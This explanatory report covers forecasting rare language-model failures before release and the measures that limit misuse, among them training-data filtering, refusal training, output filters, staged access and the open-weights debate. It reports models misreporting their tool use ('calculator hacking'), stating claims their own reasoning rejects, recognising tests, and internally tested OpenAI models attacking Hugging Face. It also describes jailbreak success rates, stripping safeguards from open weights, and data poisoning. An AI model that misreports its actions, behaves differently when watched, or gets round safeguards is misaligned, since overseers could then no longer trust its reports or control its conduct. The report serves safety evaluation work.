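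The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because one model wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the line to extend that far, but checking would require the huge test that the method is meant to avoid.

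### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make test queries resemble real ones, because it can reuse conversations that people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
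2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a list of misbehaviors and the instructions for grading them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, including harassment, disallowed sexual content and lying about the results of a search. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models and left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

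OpenAI's older method is a set of hard prompts, real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Both this method and the simulation cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the prompts couldn't register a change. Excluding those three cases, the hard prompts were right on seven of ten, which narrows the simulation's lead.

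Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating things its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
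| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21. An estimate that assumed no change from the previous model would have been off by only a factor of three.

On average, the simulation's forecasts were no better than that assumption (*p* = 0.66), although they were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. The simulation did better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates were nearly stable. Before release, the developer doesn't know which rates will be stable.

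OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After release, but before looking at the results, it revised them using an improved simulation. The researchers then looked at the results and found two errors in the figures they were comparing against. Correcting these errors made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. They report all three versions and say that the simulation's remaining advantage over hard prompts in forecasting rates (*p* = 0.047) does not count as confirmation.

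Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. The results should have matched the model's real behavior, but in the worst cases they didn't, because the simulation had run the model through different software from the live service. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the mismatch. If the fix works, forecasts for later models should be noticeably more accurate.

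### What a simulation can and cannot detect

Replayed conversations are much harder for a model to recognize as tests than standard evaluations are. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model may behave better when it detects a test. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo Research did not treat its low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way.

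Simulation can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that could still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

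New kinds of misbehavior have to be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If so, it would very probably find any new misbehavior that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. There is little evidence for the assumption, because the only new misbehavior known to have appeared in these releases, calculator hacking, was fairly common. The search would have caught it before GPT-5.1 came out, but the researchers ran that check after the release.

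Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other computers, and letting an unreleased model do that could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. This model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the day of that conversation, and past tool responses. A judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the second model didn't have those aids, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

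OpenAI now uses simulation to measure failures before it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, estimated that 0.056% of replies might break the company's harassment policy, or 560,000 in a billion. The estimate does not account for the filters around the model, which should stop some of these replies. The report calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur in as many as one in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that seeing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

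Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, a little better than chance. These results are encouraging given that the conversations were two or three years out of date, but the conversations came from ChatGPT and might work less well for another company's models.

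### Making rare failures common

Researchers can measure a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers by sampling from a model that fails far more often and correcting for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues make a model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. They then weight each harmful answer from this unsafe version by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

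Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version does so once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version will contain about 50. If the original is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe version to write each of those 50, together they count as 50 × 0.001, or 0.05, of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives the original's correct failure rate, one in 10,000.

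The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, those answers get almost no weight, and the estimate depends on a few samples. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a version that is unsafe but still similar to the original, for example by using the unsafe version for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

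The method needs the model's weights, a reliable judge and a fixed list of questions. The fixed list is a serious limitation, because small changes in wording had very large effects. The researchers had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to get around refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. The 19% would be easy to confirm, but the one in a million is uncertain because the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per question.

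The estimates for 30% of the rewordings also closely predicted the worst case among the rest. The random split probably put versions of most questions in both parts, so predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RARETRAP that needs no access to the weights. It breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens in response to a short random prompt:

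- They sent 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, which had at least 492 tokens.
- They varied those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 that all passed 492 tokens. The top 10% of these reached 1,022.
- They did the same again, and the top 10% reached 2,243.
- In the last set, 23.3% reached 6,000.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would probably have produced one such reply or none, which is too few to estimate a rate.

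RARETRAP requires a gradual measure of severity, so that the researchers can tell which prompts are getting closer to the failure. The length of a reply is ideal for this. It is less obvious how to score a refusal by how close it came to giving instructions for a bomb. Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but rarely hurt anyone.

The prompts are also artificial. A random process picks 40 tokens using a small second model's vocabulary, and replacing that second model changed some estimates a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often something will happen in real use. They checked the method against ordinary sampling only for events common enough to sample, so its accuracy for much rarer events is unknown.

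In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used similar steps, but varied the model's internal numbers instead of its prompts. The method requires access to those numbers, and they tried it only on very small transformers, with up to four layers. They also tested only a simple event, in which a particular token became the model's most likely next token.

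Their study shows that the best method can depend on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. A method that searches for prompts that trigger the event may find none and give an estimate of zero, which is reassuring but may be badly wrong. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method was usually the best. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer the older method and accept more false alarms.

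### Adaptive users, long conversations and open weights

All these methods start from a fixed set of prompts, but people change what they ask in response to a new model. If one person finds a wording that gets past the refusals and posts it online, a query that was one in a billion may arrive thousands of times the next day. Ordinary users also ask a more capable model to do things they wouldn't have asked of the old one. Changes in what people asked caused only modest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, but the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to each other. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the errors would stay modest after a big jump in capability.

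Developers partly make up for the limits of pre-release testing with automated attackers that read each answer and change their approach. For Astra, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt up to a set number. This is a demanding standard, but the result depends on how good the attacker is at finding new approaches, and OpenAI can't infer from it how many people will attack the model after release.

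Other harm builds up over weeks, through replies that each look acceptable, but deployment simulation grades one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehavior that a grader can see in a single reply. For one of their 20 categories, encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, the simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1. Other categories had errors as large, so conversation length isn't necessarily the cause.

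For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and graded every reply. These tests can reveal whether a model's replies become unsafe after 50 messages, but not what happens to someone who comes back every night for a year. Deliberate misuse can also be spread across conversations, as a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a plan. OpenAI says its automated systems for GPT-5.6 look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. Those systems work on real traffic, so they can find such a pattern only after it has begun.

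The developer of an open-weight model can run a simulation on public conversations before releasing the weights, but it can't then compare the forecast with real use of copies on other people's computers. The forecast also covers only the model as released. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions without retraining, to measure how rarely the originals fail. Anyone who downloads the weights can make an unsafe version the same way and keep using it.

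## What can limit the harm while access stays wide?

A developer can limit harm when choosing the training data, training the model's behavior, running the service, and deciding who gets the model. How well each measure works depends partly on who can undo it.

| Measure | Who can undo it | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous text out of training | Anyone with the weights, enough of the missing text and enough computing power | A model that knows less about the subject |
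| Training the model to refuse | Anyone with the weights, and some users of a hosted service | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | Only the company, though some users get past them | Wrongly blocked messages and less privacy |
| Limiting who gets the model | The company, or a rival that releases a similar model | No access for those left out |

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

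The gaps in training text that cause hallucinations can also serve as a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological weapons. A program first checks each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that are actually about dangerous biology. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total.

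The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them harmless questions on related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower than one trained on unfiltered data, and in one format they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

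Filtering is also hard to undo. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, while the filtered models still substantially resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed. But that training took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded group could train for much longer.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the same information without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because novices in the computer-based biology trial did much better with models than with the internet alone.

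Dropping whole documents from training data also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, and filtering had more effect on larger models. The model could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to know a subject to recognize what to refuse.

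The same experiment suggests that filtering could make a model less useful, since a chatbot that knows no medicine is of little use to a nurse. Filtering is most attractive when few people need the knowledge it removes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, add that it may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Developers also struggle to find every harmful document in a huge dataset. Attackers may have planted some of them, and as few as 250 planted documents can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

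Two newer methods go beyond filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting it. Its one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the dangerous knowledge but trains the model to use it only after a special marker, which the company's servers can add and users can't. A company could then unlock the knowledge for a vetted laboratory. This depends on the company controlling the servers, so it suits a hosted model much better than an open-weight one.

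### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Leading developers rarely publish results with and without such cuts, but Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
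| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The new training had raised the model's score by 57 points. The cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain, though they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

One reason may be that Moonshot removed security material only late in training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company filtered it out of a late stage of training on text and out of reinforcement learning. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well filtering from the start of training would work.

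Useful knowledge is also harder to separate from hacking than from biological weapons. Someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program already understands much of what an attacker needs to know. Maier reports that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from security material in its general training. Moonshot kept the ordinary programming tasks, because a coding model without them would have few buyers.

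Outside tests suggest that the released model is still very capable at hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on simulated company networks. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to rank them. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, and no human defenders were trying to stop them, so a well-defended company might have kept both out.

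### Training the model to refuse

In post-training, developers can reward a model for declining harmful requests, but this usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the view that safety training adds a "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which later training can remove. This can happen by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, a leading post-training safeguard quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the harmful knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could weaken the safeguards in the same way without noticing.

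Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information in the prompt, but the same post-training safeguard did, by disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, though no combination of safeguards withstood two kinds of attack used together.

Skilled attackers still often get past the safeguards on hosted models. Bengio and colleagues report that these attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, based on developers' reported tests of models released in 2024 and 2025. Success rates had been falling, but one public competition still produced over 60,000 successful attacks. In a newer but much smaller test by GAO, investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots.

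If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of success in ten attempts means about 7% per attempt. That would stop most people who try only once, but someone who made 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. If the company closed the account after three failures, the chance of success would fall to 19%, at least until the attacker opened another account. Refusals therefore work much better when the company also watches for repeated attempts.

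Some developers rarely use refusals as a safeguard against hacking. AISI's testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of their tasks, so they did not need to modify it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar result from an earlier British and American evaluation of Kimi K3. It therefore hardly matters who could remove these models' safeguards against hacking.

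Refusals can also stop people who mean no harm. A nurse may ask how much of a drug is fatal, and a security engineer may need a working attack to test a patch. A model trained to refuse more often usually refuses more of these people as well.

### Filters, monitoring and account bans

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards outside the model. Classifiers can check each message and each reply, and other programs can look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Staff can review suspicious accounts and close them. Users can't switch any of this off, and the company can update a classifier within hours of learning about a new way to evade it.

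When harmful messages are rare, a filter can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks one harmless message in 1,000. Out of a million messages, it would block 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it would block about 2.5 million harmless ones. A company can send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check, but this adds cost and delay, and people may end up reading private conversations.

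Bengio and colleagues describe the usual response to imperfect safeguards, which is to use several in a row. If one layer stops 80% of attacks and a second stops 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. But an attack that gets past the first layer may well get past the second, especially if the developer trained both on the same examples. If the second layer stops only half of what the first misses, 10% get through.

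It is unclear how much harm these layers prevent in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that important gaps remain in the evidence on real-world effectiveness, partly because models and attacks change so quickly. Counting banned accounts would not fill these gaps, since a company could ban more accounts because it had more criminal users, better detection or stricter rules. It would help to know how many banned people came back, how many switched to another model, and how many innocent users lost their accounts.

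Watermarks, hidden signals that show a model produced a text or image, can help researchers trace it after it has left the service, but fairly simple editing can remove them. They are also of limited use against ordinary fraud, because victims rarely check an e-mail for a watermark.

### Staged access and models kept internal

A company can also release a model to a small group first. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview for "trusted partners" only. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the limit so it could assess the model's abilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking.

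If the first users of a new model include companies that maintain widely used software, staged access can give them time to repair flaws before criminals have a similar tool. This head start is limited because open-weight models catch up within months, and it helps only those whom the model's developer or the government selects. In June 2026, according to Martin, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. A hospital in another country could not use that model to find the same flaws in its own software.

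Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some people want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common each view is.

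Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but it doesn't prevent the company's own mistakes or harmful actions by the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, OpenAI models that were in internal testing and unavailable to the public attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

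The public can still get some benefit from a model it can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof. But the company decides which problems its model works on, so a small business or a patient with a rare disease would have to hope that the company chose theirs.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights want to avoid that dependence. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. A business can adapt the model to its work and keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or loses permission to serve foreign customers. Several companies can host the same model, so they compete on price.

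Safety research depends on open weights too. Outsiders could not have run most of the experiments on planning, memorization and rare failures without access to the models' internal numbers. O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test the safeguards. AISI warns about the hacking skills of open-weight models, but it also lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, collaboration and safety research among the benefits of these models.

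Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The same argument applies to people a vetting process would overlook, such as a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies use.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, cites an estimate that open-source software could add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies have looked at open-weight AI specifically. The estimate may not apply to open-weight AI, because people can't read and correct billions of unlabeled parameters the way they can open-source software.

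### The case for restriction

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. This benefits a hospital that relies on the model, but it also makes a dangerous release permanent. Even if the developer publishes a better version, people who want the dangerous one can keep it.

Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. These generators are not language models, but they show that people are already removing safeguards from downloadable models and using the modified models to cause serious harm.

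One cautious developer can't prevent such harm alone, because another may release a similar model. CFG therefore proposes a tiered system that would let developers release a model openly only after showing that it is safe enough. This would be difficult because the tests would have to cover both the model itself and what people could turn it into. Countries would also have to agree on the standard, since people anywhere can download a model that one country allows. Companies' own rules are a partial substitute. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing their tests and safeguards, but each sets its own limits.

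### Which facts would settle it?

Part of the dispute is about values. Linford (2026), in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Politico* that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access. People who expect the same amount of harm can still disagree about whether broad access is worth it. The dispute is also about several facts.

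The first is how much a new open model adds to what people can already use. This depends on restrictions as well as ability, because a closed model that blocks most hacking requests may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker one that never refuses. Moonshot defends its release by saying that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months, but this compares only abilities. Other open models are a better comparison. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, which would mean that K3.1 Pro added little on these tasks, although it added a great deal compared with Kimi K3.

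It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can use the same model to search their own software for flaws, and they know that software better than outsiders do. But a repair protects only the users who install it, and an attacker needs only one computer without it. The answer could differ between a large cloud company that updates its machines overnight and a clinic that runs ten-year-old software. Investigators could study this by recording how long each flaw stays unrepaired after an open-weight model becomes able to exploit it.

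Keeping a model's weights private adds less safety than supporters hope if skilled attackers can usually get past the safeguards on the hosted version. The company would still have records and could close accounts, which would matter most if many criminals give up after a ban.

Better filtering could narrow the dispute, because a model that had never learned the most dangerous material would be safer to release. But filtering has not been shown to work on the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering works better on larger models, but a larger model may also work out missing facts from the remaining data, or look them up with a search tool. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same with-and-without comparison as Moonshot. For open-weight models, the comparison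 would be most useful if it also included how much further training it takes to restore the missing skill.
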